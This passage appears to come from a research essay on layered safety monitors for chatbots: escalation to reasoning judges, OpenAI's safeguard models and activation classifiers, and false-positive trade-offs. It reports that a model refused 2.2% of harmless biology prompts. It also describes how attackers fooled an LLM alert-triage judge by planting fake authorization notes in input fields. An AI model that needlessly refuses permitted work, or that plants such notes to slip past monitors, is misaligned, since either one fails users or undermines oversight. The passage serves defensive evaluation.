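ResponseGuard had an error rate of 17.2% on all cases and 5.5% on the half where it was most confident, so it must have been wrong on about 28.9% of the other half. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* proposes sending these less certain cases to a reasoning judge or a person but doesn't measure how well either would do on them. A second judge with a 20% error rate on those cases would reduce the overall error rate from 17.2% to 12.8%.

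Sending half of all cases to the second judge also saves little time. With GuardReasoner-VL in that role, the average would be 5.1 seconds per input. As with Google's upper threshold, the second judge would not recheck the fast classifier's confident false alarms.

### gpt-oss-safeguard and OpenAI's monitors

OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard in October 2025 as an open version of Safety Reasoner, a judge it uses internally. OpenAI trained Safety Reasoner by rewarding it for matching experts' judgements on whether texts broke a policy. Because the policy is part of the input, an operator can change the rules without retraining the model.

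OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) says that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still be more accurate than the reasoning model, and that reasoning takes too much time and computation to run on all of a platform's content. In some recent launches, OpenAI spent up to 16% of its total computation on safety reasoning. The model's user guide advises operators to screen content with smaller classifiers first. The guide's most detailed output format includes a confidence field, but the sample value is the word "high", which is too coarse for setting a strict threshold.

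OpenAI follows the same advice with Safety Reasoner. Small classifiers with high recall pick out content on topics such as biology and self-harm, and Safety Reasoner then decides whether that content breaks the policy. It sometimes runs while the user is reading the answer, which avoids a delay but means it may intervene too late.

Screening by topic rather than by suspicion concentrates false positives among people who often write about that topic. If 2% of messages concern biology and the reasoning judge wrongly flags 1% of the harmless biology messages, the false-positive rate over all traffic is about 0.02%. A biologist's rate is still about 1%, because the first stage escalates nearly everything a biologist writes. A topic filter may also miss a request that hides its subject, as with the chemicals disguised as food flavorings.

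OpenAI has since added classifiers that read the model's activations. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes how they work in a model released in September 2026. When the activations suggest that harmful content may be coming, the system pauses the answer while a separate check determines what to do. If the first stage raised a false alarm and the check clears the answer, the user only has to wait briefly.

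The system card also says that OpenAI trains Astra to refuse dangerous biology requests separately from its classifiers, "to decorrelate our safeguards". Unlike in an escalation system, either safeguard can stop an answer alone. If the model refuses 90% of harmful requests, the monitor catches 80% and their misses are independent, together they stop 98%. But their false-positive rates add up instead of multiplying. In OpenAI's biology tests, Astra needlessly refused 2.2% of harmless prompts before any monitor acted. Those prompts are not a sample of ordinary traffic, but the result shows why a monitor's refusal rate can understate how often users are refused.

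### When the second stage discards real attacks

A second judge that dismisses too much can look excellent if the operator counts only false alarms. Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, measured this in computer security, where language models increasingly sort alerts before human analysts see them. Canale simulated a large company's network with 73 attacks and ordinary activity that resembled them. The first stage combined weak warning signs into alerts and detected 39 of the attacks. A Gemini model then read each alert and could close it as harmless:

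| Second stage | False alarms per day | Detected attacks discarded | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7 | – | 53.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 flash-lite | 2.7 | 17 of 39 | 30.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 flash-lite, with limits | 7.3 | 11 of 39 | 38.4% |
| Gemini 4 | 3.3 | 12 of 39 | 37.0% |

Gemini 4 removed 90% of the false alarms and raised the precision of alerts from 57% to 88%, but it also discarded nearly a third of the attacks that the first stage had found. Over the day and a half of activity scored in the simulation, it discarded an average of eight attacks and 29 false alarms a day. That would be a bad trade for almost any company at the simulation's attack rate, but real attacks are much rarer. If they were a hundred times rarer and false alarms stayed the same, the model would remove about 370 false alarms for each attack it discarded.

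The limits in the third row let the model close an alert only if its stated confidence was at least 0.9 and the first stage's risk score was below 0.9. These limits recovered six of the 17 discarded attacks. The confidence limit fails if the model always gives the same confidence. Canale's small fine-tuned models gave a confidence of 0.9 on every answer, so the limit never stopped them from closing an alert.

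Canale then built a better first stage and sent its riskiest alerts directly to analysts, which works like Google's upper threshold. In three simulations, the first stage detected 127 of 209 attacks, and 102 of those reached analysts regardless of the model's verdict. Gemini 4 cut false alarms from 17.8 to 5.8 a day and discarded none of the other 25 detected attacks. In three new simulations, it discarded four attacks.

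The model closed many alerts that showed signs of an attack, but in the first three simulations each of those attacks had also triggered another alert that stayed open. A chatbot user who sends one harmful message triggers no second alert, so a safety judge's mistakes would be harder to recover from. Canale also tested attackers who wrote cover stories into fields they controlled, such as a note that the operations team had authorized a debugging program. With up to eight tries, they got flash-lite to close 56% of the cases it had not closed on its own. A chatbot user has even more room for such stories, since the judge reads the user's own words.

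### Should the second judge be a general-purpose model?

*The bitter lesson of misuse detection* argues for using a capable general-purpose model as the judge. In early 2025, researchers at CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, compared specialized products with general models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3.5, which they asked only whether a prompt was harmful. The general models did much better on a score that gave half its weight to false positives. Some products recognized familiar jailbreak wording but not harmful content, so they missed direct questions about making a bomb and flagged a jailbreak template that asked for a hot chocolate recipe. The comparison left out Anthropic's classifiers and was somewhat unfair, since several products were built only to detect jailbreaks.

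Escalation largely answers the usual objection to large judges, which is that checking every message with a model as large as the chatbot roughly doubles the computation. If the large model reads only 5% of messages, it adds about 5% to the computation. A separate check can be worthwhile even when the judge and the chatbot are the same model, because models often answer questions that they would label as harmful if asked. CeSIA's researchers found such contradictions on about 30% of prompts for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

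Training for the task can still matter more than general ability. OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) tested models on several policies at once and counted an answer as correct only if the model applied every policy correctly. Safety Reasoner scored 52.2%, the larger gpt-oss-safeguard model 46.3%, and GPT-5 with reasoning, a far more capable general model, 43.2%. On ToxicChat, however, GPT-5 had a slightly higher F1 than gpt-oss-safeguard, 81.0% against 79.3%.

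A bigger general model isn't always the better choice either. In Canale's first simulation, Gemini 4 discarded fewer attacks than flash-lite but cost about ten times as much. Kramár and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Flash was a better second stage than the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro at every level of spending.

General models seem to cope better with unfamiliar attacks. When attacks were rewritten as stories, Flash missed half as many as the probe did. But Flash also wrongly flagged 14.1% of legitimate security questions, compared with 0.3% of ordinary short prompts. A first stage mostly escalates prompts like those security questions, so an operator choosing a second judge should compare candidates on escalated traffic. The false-positive rate on ordinary messages can be far lower than the rate on escalated ones.
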